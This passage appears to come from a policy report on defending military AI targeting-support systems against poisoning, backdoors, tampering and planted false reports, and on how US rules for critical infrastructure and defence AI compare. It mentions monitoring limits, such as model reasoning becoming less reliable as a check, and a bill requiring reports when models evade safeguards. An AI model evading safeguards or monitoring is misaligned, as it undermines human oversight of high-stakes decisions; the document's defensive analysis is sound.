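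This does not stop a false claim from influencing a ranking, as the forum post about the north bridge did. A second rule could cap the effect of unverified claims. If all such claims together could raise the estimated chance of closure to no more than 20 per cent, the north road's expected time would rise from 3.25 to 4 hours. That is still less than the south road's 4.5 hours, so the ranking would not change. The cap works only if each claim keeps its source label when another model summarises it.

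If the post is true, however, a convoy that followed the capped ranking would reach a closed bridge, so the system should also prompt someone to check the bridge before the convoy leaves. These rules protect integrity but reduce speed, and designers would have to test how often they block useful information.

### Three sources or one

Suppose three sources each wrongly report a launcher at 5 per cent of empty sites. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong at 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per cent of empty sites, or one in 8,000. If all three rely on the same feed, they can all be wrong at up to 5 per cent of empty sites, or one in 20. Their agreement may therefore be 400 times weaker as evidence than if the sources were independent.

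Even a small shared cause of error can make all three sources much more likely to be wrong together. Suppose a common feed is wrong 1 per cent of the time and misleads all three sources when it is, while the rest of their errors are independent. All three will then be wrong together about 1 per cent of the time, which is 80 times the figure for full independence. Fixing or replacing the feed would reduce this risk, but buying a fourth source that uses the same feed would hardly help.

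An attacker who controls a shared feed can make all three sources wrong about a chosen site every time. Engineers should therefore count how many separate things an enemy would have to corrupt. Two drones from different makers count as one if the same server processes their images, while a drone and a foot patrol probably count as two.

Requiring sources to agree also means missing more real targets. If each of three sources independently misses a real launcher 5 per cent of the time, requiring all three to report it would miss 14 per cent of real launchers. A commander might reasonably demand three sources for a site near a school and accept two for a site in open desert.

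### Known-answer tests and logs

Staff can also check a running system with cases whose answers they already know, such as pictures of their own vehicles at known positions. If the cases enter through the normal sensor feed and someone compares the result on the analyst's screen with the known answer, the test covers the databases and the display as well as the model. Staff must keep these cases off the real target list.

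The number of cases in a known-answer test determines what it can find. If an attack affects 1 per cent of the cases the test could draw on, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and a sample of 300 has a 5 per cent chance. Known-answer tests are therefore good at catching a broken feed or a general decline in accuracy, but poor at catching a targeted attack or a backdoor that only a trigger activates.

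Logs help staff investigate targeted attacks afterwards. For each recommendation, a useful log records the inputs, sources, model version, output and the user's decision. An intruder will want to erase the evidence, so each entry can include a hash of the previous one. If staff keep a copy of the latest hash on a separate system, they can then detect changes to old entries. If the forum post about the bridge proves false, staff can search the log for every plan that relied on it. For language models, a log can also include the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable check.

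Logs prevent nothing by themselves. Someone has to read them and investigate clusters of errors.

### Falling back and restoring a clean version

When staff suspect an attack, they need a way to continue without the AI, but this fallback will be slow. If 20 people with the Maven Smart System really do the work of 2,000, those 20 could handle only roughly 1 per cent as many targets without it. In a campaign like the one in Iran, that would mean three or four a day instead of 340. A commander would have to decide in advance which decisions matter most and keep enough people in practice to make them without the AI. The fallback also needs a separate source of data, because analysts who work manually from a corrupted database will repeat its errors.

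Technicians have to restore a clean version of the model, and the difficulty depends on what the attacker changed. If the attacker swapped a model file last week, technicians can reload the signed original within hours. If a backdoor came from the supplier, every saved copy contains it, and the force needs a different model.

Databases are harder to restore because they change constantly. Suppose an intruder began adding false reports on day 10 and staff discover it on day 40. Restoring the day 9 copy removes the false reports but also a month of genuine intelligence. With good provenance records, technicians can add the genuine reports back and leave out everything from the compromised source, including notes that other agents derived from it. Without such records, they have to either keep some of the false reports or lose the month of intelligence. Staff also need to recheck any pending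 strikes that the system recommended after day 10, because cleaning the database does not correct orders already issued.

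## What protection does critical infrastructure get, and does it work?

Technical defences work only if someone pays for them, maintains them and checks them. Governments try to ensure this for power grids, nuclear plants and other critical infrastructure through voluntary help and binding rules. In the United States, official designation as critical infrastructure mostly brings voluntary help, while the binding rules come from separate laws for each sector. Those laws require nuclear plants to undergo mock armed assaults but require very little of many water utilities.

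### What designation means in the United States

A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that Congress wrote this definition shortly after the attacks of 11 September, with terrorism in mind. The definition fits a destroyed dam better than a computer system that keeps running but gives wrong answers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates federal work on critical infrastructure, later listed 55 "national critical functions". CISA's definition of these functions also covers corruption, which is closer to the problem of misleading recommendations.

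There are 16 sectors, each with a lead agency that works with companies to assess risks and plan for emergencies.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
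| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation, including pipelines |
| Defense | Defence industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture, and Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

The defence industrial base is a critical infrastructure sector made up of the companies that develop, make and maintain military systems, so it includes a contractor that builds an AI-DSS for the Pentagon. According to CISA's *Defense Industrial Base Sector*, the sector excludes commercial power, communications and transport, even where the armed forces depend on them. The military's own information systems follow separate security rules.

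Belonging to a critical infrastructure sector imposes few duties on owners, who remain responsible for assessing their own risks and deciding what to spend. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that they can get free incident response, security software and threat intelligence. The article, which covers a proposal to make AI the seventeenth sector, quotes a former CISA official who describes the existing 16 as "all over the place" in how they function.

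The government has also struggled to decide which assets within a sector matter most. By 2006 its national database had grown to 77,069 entries, including petting zoos and water parks. A stricter list contained 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier, but CISA and other users told government auditors that the results were of little use.

### Voluntary cooperation in late 2026

Attackers often use the same method on several companies in turn, so one victim's warning can protect the others. But a company that admits to a weakness risks lawsuits, bad publicity and trouble with regulators. From 2006, a framework called the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let companies and officials discuss attacks and weaknesses in private. The Trump administration abolished it in March 2025, and some sectors, including oil and natural gas, then cut back their dealings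 with the government, according to the think tank FDD (2026).

The Department of Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI in July 2026 to replace CIPAC. Smart Cities Dive reports that it has a similar structure but lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and that it runs for two years unless the department renews it. A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that share threat information. It lapsed for several weeks in 2025, and a stopgap extends its protections only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups are pressing Congress to renew it (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

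CISA also has less help to offer. In September 2026 it ended six free security assessments for infrastructure operators, which the head of one industry coalition blamed on "severe budget cuts" (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). The agency has since begun a yearlong review of its services while it rebuilds after losing staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). A voluntary system can therefore weaken quickly even if the threat stays the same.

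### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells nuclear plant owners what kind of attack they must be able to defeat. This "design basis threat" includes well-trained armed attackers, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattack. The public regulation gives only an outline, and owners receive the details in confidence. Because the threat is specified, an inspector can check a plant's defences against it instead of judging whether the plant is secure in general.

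The 2009 cyber rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires "high assurance" that a plant's digital systems for safety, security and emergency response can withstand cyberattacks up to the design basis threat. It explicitly covers attacks on the integrity of data and software, as well as those that steal information or shut systems down. Owners must identify the systems and devices that need protection, defend them in layers and keep the programme up to date.

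NRC guidance recommends that data flow only outwards from the most sensitive systems. Many plants enforce this with a data diode, a device that can physically transmit in only one direction. Engineers in the office can see the reactor's temperature but can't send a command back. An AI-DSS could not use this arrangement because it has to take in outside information.

NRC inspectors review each plant's cyber programme about every two years. At least once every three years, a trained team stages a mock armed assault on the plant. The owner must notify the NRC within one hour of discovering a cyberattack that harmed a safety, security or emergency function, or within four hours if the attack could have done such harm but did not.

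Another NRC rule excuses owners from designing their plants to withstand attacks by an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government, because it treats defence against enemy states as the government's job. States are the most likely attackers of a military AI-DSS, so a threat description copied from the nuclear industry could leave out the most important attackers.

These requirements may soon change. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, is meant to make the security regulations more efficient. The NRC says it would replace prescriptive requirements with a performance-based framework, which would give owners more freedom to choose how they meet a goal. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) include a new version of the guide on reactor cybersecurity. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in *US Nuclear Power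 Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could use the new rules to weaken their defences and save money.

### The power grid

After a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes and enforces them under a federal regulator's supervision. Its security standards cover staff access, network boundaries, software updates, suppliers, and recovery after an attack.

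The requirements depend on how much damage the loss of a facility could do. A control centre that manages a large region must meet all of them, while a small generating station must meet only a few. NERC's standards mostly don't cover the local distribution networks that carry electricity to homes, which are instead regulated under state rules that vary widely.

Auditors visit the main grid operators about every three years, and the maximum fine is over $1.5 million per violation per day. Actual fines are much smaller than this maximum implies. NERC's best-known security penalty, in 2019, was $10 million for 127 violations by one company, which journalists identified as Duke Energy. Duke's 2018 revenue was about $24.5 billion, so the fine would equal less than four hours of revenue. A fine that small gives a company little financial reason to improve its security, although repeated audits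 and the cost of correcting each violation add to the pressure.

### Pipelines, chemicals and water

For years, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had the legal power to regulate pipeline security but relied on voluntary standards. Government auditors found that in 2014 its pipeline security branch had the equivalent of one full-time employee. In May 2021, criminals encrypted business computers at the Colonial Pipeline Company, which then shut down its pipeline as a precaution. The shutdown disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week.

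TSA responded with binding directives that required operators to report incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and assess their weaknesses, and later to separate their business networks from the ones that control pumps and valves. The first set of technical requirements was so detailed that operators complained it did not suit their equipment, and in 2022 TSA changed it to specify outcomes instead. The directives expire after about a year, so TSA has to keep renewing them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

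Binding rules can also disappear. A federal programme to stop terrorists from obtaining dangerous chemicals lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill. Since then, chemical plants have had to follow only the security measures that other laws require, and any others are voluntary.

Water has the weakest federal rules of these sectors. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to certify every five years that they have done so, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations challenged this in court, and the EPA withdrew the requirement within eight months.

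The EPA said in May 2024 that over 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September violated basic requirements of the 2018 law, and that some had never changed their equipment's default passwords. Later that year, its inspector general reported that an internet-based scan of 1,062 large systems had found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, which together served about 27 million people.

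### Incident reporting and the European approach

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 to create one reporting duty across all sectors. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

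Under the rule, companies would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives an estimate of 316,244 affected organisations. Many already report to other regulators. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

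For a military system, a 72-hour reporting deadline could be far too long. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, US forces would strike about 1,000 targets in that time. The 72 hours also start only when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so an attack that nobody notices never has to be reported. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) finds that reporting rules in nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biology define an incident clearly and include near misses or early signs of harm. For an AI-DSS, this could mean reporting a false recommendation that a reviewer caught before the strike.

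The European Union's NIS2 directive relies much more on general law. It covers 18 sectors and requires medium-sized and large organisations to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers. An organisation must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Regulators can inspect the most important organisations without waiting for an incident and can hold their managers responsible. The maximum fine for these organisations is at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Duke's revenue, that would be about $490 million, 49 times the 2019 penalty.

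NIS2 has been slow to take effect. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so. The directive also excludes government bodies that work on defence or national security, so it is a model for protecting military AI but does not itself protect it.

### Volt Typhoon and the evidence on results

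In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI announced that a Chinese state hacking group called Volt Typhoon had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The group mainly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the networks, so there was little malicious software for scanners to find. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war, because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary espionage.

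One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that supplies electricity and water. The security company Dragos found that the intruders had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days. The utility learned of the intrusion from the FBI. As a local distributor, it probably had few duties under NERC's standards, but the group also reached larger organisations.

Volt Typhoon is strong evidence that a capable state can stay hidden in civilian infrastructure for years. An intruder with that much time in a military supplier's network could study its databases and choose which entries to change. The case is weaker evidence that the rules are useless, because nobody knows how many other intrusions they prevented. The agencies said the group had access to business networks that it could use to reach industrial controls, but there is no public evidence that it caused an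 outage.

No known cyberattack has caused a blackout in the United States, though one in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 customers in 2015. NERC's standards may be part of the reason, but there would also be no blackouts if an enemy had access to the grid and was saving it for a war. Comparing sectors does not show whether stricter rules work either. Nuclear plants have stricter rules than water systems, but they also have more money, more specialists and older control equipment with fewer internet connections.

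Official evaluations provide limited evidence on whether this protection works. The Congressional Research Service found few rigorous studies of whether voluntary partnerships work. In 2023, government auditors reported that only one lead agency, the EPA, had procedures for tracking whether its efforts were effective. The EPA is responsible for water, which shows that an agency can measure a problem and still lack the power to fix it. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the two agencies in charge of food and agriculture had not fully met five of 16 legal requirements. Both agencies blamed a lack of money and staff.

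Spending figures are also incomplete because private owners pay for much of the protection, and their total spending is largely unknown. The White House requested $2.6 billion for protecting critical infrastructure in the 2002 budget and, after the September 2001 attacks, $12.2 billion in the 2004 budget. CISA alone was receiving about $3 billion a year before the recent cuts.

### A yardstick of six features

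The stronger regimes differ from the weaker ones in six ways, which can also serve to assess the protection of military AI:

- **Named authority:** one organisation is responsible for security and has the power to act.
- **Specified threat:** defenders know what kind of attacker they must be able to stop.
- **Binding standards:** the law sets a minimum level of security.
- **Independent inspection:** people outside the organisation check its defences.
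- **Incident reporting:** operators must report attacks by a deadline.
- **Money with penalties:** someone funds the work, and neglecting it has a cost.

| Feature | Nuclear plants | Power grid | Pipelines | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named authority | NRC | NERC, under a federal regulator | TSA | EPA, with limited powers over cybersecurity |
| Specified threat | Yes, excluding enemy states | No common one | No common one | Each system assesses its own |
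| Binding standards | Yes | Yes, but few for small facilities | Yes, through temporary directives | Assessments and plans only |
| Independent inspection | Regular, with mock assaults | Regular audits | TSA reviews | Occasional |
| Incident reporting | Within one hour for the worst attacks | Within one hour for serious incidents | Within 24 hours | No general federal duty until CIRCIA takes effect |
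| Money with penalties | Owners pay; the NRC can fine or close a plant | Customers mostly pay; fines are usually small | Owners pay; TSA can fine them | Local budgets; penalties do not cover weak security as such |

The table shows whether a regime has each feature, not how well the feature works. For example, an audit that checks only paperwork would count as inspection, although a mock attack would reveal much more. The features also depend on each other. Reporting deadlines achieve little if nobody can detect an attack, and inspectors need a standard to enforce when they find a weakness.

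### Three meanings of "comparable"

An effort to protect military AI "comparable" to that for critical infrastructure could mean equal spending, equal rules or equal results, and these can differ widely. If the government divided $1 billion equally among the country's roughly 55 nuclear plant sites, each would receive about $18 million, but the same sum divided among about 50,000 community water systems would give each $20,000, too little to pay for a single security specialist.

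Suppose a power company faces ten serious attacks a year, and every $10 million it spends on security halves the number that succeed. It would have to spend about $33 million to reduce that number to one. An AI-DSS that faced 100 attacks a year would still suffer ten successful ones after the same spending, and its owner would have to spend about $66 million in total to reduce them to one.

The same rules could protect the AI-DSS less well than the power company. They might stop 90 per cent of the attacks they were written for but do nothing about false reports that arrive through normal channels. If 40 of 100 attacks on the AI-DSS used such reports, all 40 would succeed, along with six of the other 60. In total, 46 attacks would succeed even though the system complied with every rule.

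Equal results are closest to what a commander needs but the hardest to measure. A power company can count the hours its customers go without electricity, but a military force may never learn how many of its AI system's recommendations were false. It could instead measure how long a red team stays hidden in its network, or how many planted errors its staff miss. A utility could run a similar test on its control room, and the two results could then be compared.

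## How well protected are military AI systems now?

On paper, the US armed forces protect their most important AI systems better than most companies protect critical infrastructure. The general security rules for military computers are strict, but auditors have often found that the armed forces don't fully meet them. The rules for attacks specific to AI are newer, and most exist only as instructions from Congress that the Pentagon has not yet publicly carried out.

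### The rules for national security systems

A national security system is a government information system used for intelligence, command of forces, weapons or similar functions, or one that handles classified information. The definition covers the Maven Smart System on classified networks. An interagency committee writes the security rules, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) oversees them. A 2022 presidential memorandum requires agencies to encrypt data on these systems, demand more than a password at login and report incidents to the NSA.

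Each system's owner must separately rate the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, and choose safeguards to match. Integrity safeguards mainly prevent unauthorised changes to files and software. They could catch an intruder who edits a target's coordinates, but not a wooden decoy or a false forum post, which can mislead the system without any such change.

Before a system enters service, a senior official in the department that wants to use it has to authorise it in writing and accept the remaining risk. Congress has ordered mandatory timelines for these decisions on cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

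Some of the AI that armed forces rely on falls outside these rules. The legal definition excludes routine business software, such as logistics software, so a planner who uses the unclassified GenAI.mil platform to choose a convoy's route may be working outside the strictest rules. Those rules also generally do not cover a commercial developer's training computers, because the developer does not run them on the government's behalf. An attacker could therefore poison a model there before the rules apply to it.

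### What auditors found

The best-known evidence comes from a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO reported that Pentagon testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly every weapon system they tested during development between 2012 and 2017. In one case, a team of two needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

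Two of GAO's examples suggest how easily staff can miss an attack. One system's intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so users ignored it. Another system crashed so often that its operators did not suspect an attack when testers made it crash.

These findings are eight years old and concern weapons more than decision-support software. But GAO thought the testers had found only a fraction of the weaknesses, because the tests were limited. Its later audits identified some of the causes. In 2021 it found that three of the five weapons contracts it examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. In 2022 it counted more than 12,000 cyber incidents at the Pentagon since 2015, and found that many of the reports on them were incomplete.

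The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the most realistic tests. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Spending on AI security is hard to establish. Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence research agency IARPA, estimated in 2019 that less than 1 per cent of AI spending went to security. At that rate, a $10 million project would spend under $100,000 on security, less than the cost of one specialist for a year. His estimate was not audited, and no comparable public figure seems to have replaced it.

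### Three sections of the fiscal 2026 defence act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) each year to set military policy. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains the first broad US requirements for securing military AI.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a single security policy for all its AI. The policy must address seven named threats, including prompt injection, model tampering, attacks through suppliers, and serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a model file that runs when the file is loaded. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect systems from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which comes close to this report's subject of misleading recommendations.

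The list mostly covers attacks on the model and its software. It does not mention decoys or planted documents that make false claims without giving the model instructions. The Pentagon could add both, since the law makes the list a minimum.

Section 1512 also orders a review of the Pentagon's current AI security, with a report due to Congress by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps, assess the risk from AI tools that staff use without permission, and cover models from companies in foreign countries of concern. It must also list what further money or legal powers the Pentagon needs.

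*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and then make compliance a condition of its contracts. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Its requirements must be stricter where theft or tampering could do more harm, and the strictest tier must give protection "similar" to that of national security systems. This could close much of the gap at commercial developers, whose computers existing rules generally don't cover.

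The section defines the protected technology broadly enough to include source code, model parameters and training data. It does not mention the intercepts, images and web pages that a system takes in once in service, although the Pentagon could read the definition as covering them. It also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each rule against any slowdown it causes in AI development. The law does not specify how to weigh the two, so a strict framework and a mild one could both comply.

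Section 1533 creates a team from several Pentagon offices to assess AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the team will set standards for performance, testing, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the team's assessment framework will apply to models the Pentagon already uses and will come with guidelines for future purchases. Examining performance and security together could be useful, since a poisoned model and a badly trained one may produce the same errors.

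Several smaller provisions are also relevant to the attacks described in earlier sections. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but allows case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The ban could still miss a renamed Chinese model inside a supplier's product. Section 1507 prohibits the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests unless it first gives Congress a certification. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states.

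### Missed deadlines or unpublished reports

No clear public evidence shows that the Pentagon met the deadlines in sections 1512 and 1513. Besides the security policy, it owed Congress a status update on the contractor framework by 16 June. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Binders won’t stop bullets* notes that the June date has passed but does not report whether the update arrived. Another of its opinion pieces, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the August report as still owed, three weeks before the deadline.

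The Pentagon must by law send these reports to congressional committees, but it does not have to publish them. It may have delivered them on time, and it has good reason to keep a list of its weaknesses secret. But contractors cannot follow a policy they have not seen, and outsiders cannot evaluate it.

The contractor framework itself has no deadline, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out. The law firm compares it with an earlier contractor security programme that began with the fiscal 2020 act and was not complete until autumn 2025. If the framework took as long, it would arrive in late 2031.

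### The suspension of CMMC

That earlier programme is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. Companies had long been able to declare, without verification, that they met the Pentagon's security requirements. CMMC was meant to change this in stages. Phase 1 lets the Pentagon require self-assessments, and Phase 2 would have required independent assessments of many contractors from 10 November 2026, according to *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026).

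On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon will keep the self-assessments but drop the planned outside certification. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its head of acquisition, Michael Duffey, made the decision after government research suggested that the rules would drive many companies out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). The estimated cost to small businesses was more than $7 billion.

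The underlying security requirements still apply. The Pentagon also carries out some checks of its own, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By September the Pentagon had received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said more than half supported the pause. Many came from contractors, who would have had to pay for the assessments. Davies also argued that the programme relied too much on checks at a single point in time. That criticism is fair for AI, because a supplier may install a new model a month after passing an inspection.

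A reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In December, a day before Davies's confirmation hearing to become national cyber director, a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon, arguing that it had bypassed the public process for changing a rule (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). The firm has a commercial interest in restoring the paused CMMC audits, but its legal argument could still be right.

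Self-assessment is a weak safeguard for a system with many suppliers, because an attacker needs only one that wrongly believes it is secure. If an AI-DSS depends on 20 contractors, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of assessing its own security correctly, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

The pause also affects section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to build its AI framework as an extension of existing programmes and names CMMC as one of them. The Pentagon can still write the AI requirements, but the inspection system that would have checked compliance with them is on hold.

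Even a complete Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) would do little to detect a corrupted model. Its main standard, NIST SP 800-171, is designed to protect the confidentiality of sensitive information. Some of its requirements, such as controlling access and scanning for malicious software, also make tampering harder. But a contractor could meet every requirement and still deliver a vehicle detector trained on poisoned images, because the assessors don't test models.

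### The gap in Directive 3000.09

Under Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Developers must test whether a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, which in principle includes one who tries to deceive it. An AI-DSS does not have to pass this review.

Different rules can therefore apply to the same vehicle-recognition model depending on where the Pentagon installs it. The model would be part of a weapon that needs senior review if it were installed in a drone that chooses its own targets, but not if it were used in the Maven Smart System to draw yellow boxes on an analyst's screen. Yet an error in the drone might cause one wrong strike, while an error in Maven could affect many of the hundreds of targets that a force strikes in a day.

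The distinction can be justified if reviewers have the time and independent evidence to recognise a bad recommendation and stop it. Applying the directive to every AI-DSS would also be excessive, because software that schedules deliveries of blankets does not need the same review as software that ranks targets. Other rules on testing and cybersecurity still apply to an AI-DSS, but no dedicated review examines how its recommendations might lead to the use of force.

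### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed closing this gap. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (unrelated to section 1513 of the previous act) would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The revised policies would cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about using force, including planning, target development and matching weapons to targets, all of which Maven supports.

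Under the proposal, the Pentagon would have to sort systems by risk and set requirements for approval, testing, operator training and human override. It would also need procedures for rechecking a system after a significant change to its software, model or data. The Pentagon would not have to suspend anything while it wrote the policies, so Maven could continue to operate as before.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version in June. According to the Arms Control Association, this version would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, allow people to intervene, and give operators enough information to monitor them. The operational test office, which faces the two-thirds budget cut, would have to verify that systems work against "adaptive adversaries".

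Both versions also address incident reporting. The House proposal would create a Pentagon-wide programme to collect and analyse reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Its definition of an incident includes events that could have caused significant harm but did not, so a false target that a reviewer caught before the strike could count. The programme would protect people who report in good faith and give investigators access to logs and model information. For the most serious cases, the Pentagon would have to confirm that a fix was in place before anyone continued to use the system. The Senate version would set up a repository for failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses.

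The House proposal requires "prompt" reporting but sets no fixed deadline. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), calls the programme the first of its kind and notes that its details remain vague, apart from the protection for people who report. A fixed deadline would be easier to enforce, but one that is too short could produce many reports of trivial errors.

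The House passed its version of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on 22 July, and negotiators from both chambers released a combined text on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) calls the House committee's text the final version, while *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that the chambers released separate versions that still differ. The bill still needs final approval from Congress and the president's signature.

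One AI security measure has clearly survived the negotiations. Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a pilot programme for automated "data security posture management" in AI systems. Such software typically finds where an organisation stores sensitive data, who can access it and whether the settings leave it exposed. It could reveal that too many people can edit a training set, but it would not show whether the data's labels are correct.

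The larger proposals, on Directive 3000.09 and incident reporting, remain proposals until they become law. Committee drafts often change in negotiation, and even enacted requirements can take years to affect systems in use.

### The October 2026 Senate bill

A separate bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make large AI suppliers disclose more about their security. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules.

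The companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model parameters and training, and disclose suspected incidents that affect security, integrity or availability. They would also have to report when a model evaded its safeguards or took worrying actions without being asked. They would have to certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate, but a company that released a new model every month could supply three models between certifications.

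Under the bill, a company would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model parameters. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour, counted from when it judged the problem to be material, which gives it some control over the deadline. Defence contractors already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect certain sensitive information, so the bill mainly adds coverage of the models themselves.

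The $100 million threshold would cover the largest developers but probably miss many of the smaller firms that label images, fine-tune models or supply adapters. A small labelling contractor could plant a backdoor in a vehicle detector without coming near the threshold. Congress could deal with this by requiring the large companies to pass the same duties on to their suppliers.

Banks presents the bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, as a way to stop insiders and protect the American lead in AI. Gillibrand focuses more on the danger of deploying powerful models without adequate safeguards. Support from both parties improves the bill's prospects, but it was still a proposal in October.

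### The supply-chain-risk dispute with Anthropic

The law already allows the Pentagon to exclude a company from contracts for national security systems if the company poses a supply-chain risk, meaning a risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. In early 2026 the Pentagon used this power against Anthropic, whose Claude model was then running in Maven.

The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to restrict some military uses of Claude, particularly in surveillance and warfare, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits. In February the Pentagon issued an ultimatum, threatening, among other things, to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Anthropic did not give way, and later challenged the designation in court.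 In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Vincent described the dispute as still unresolved in October.

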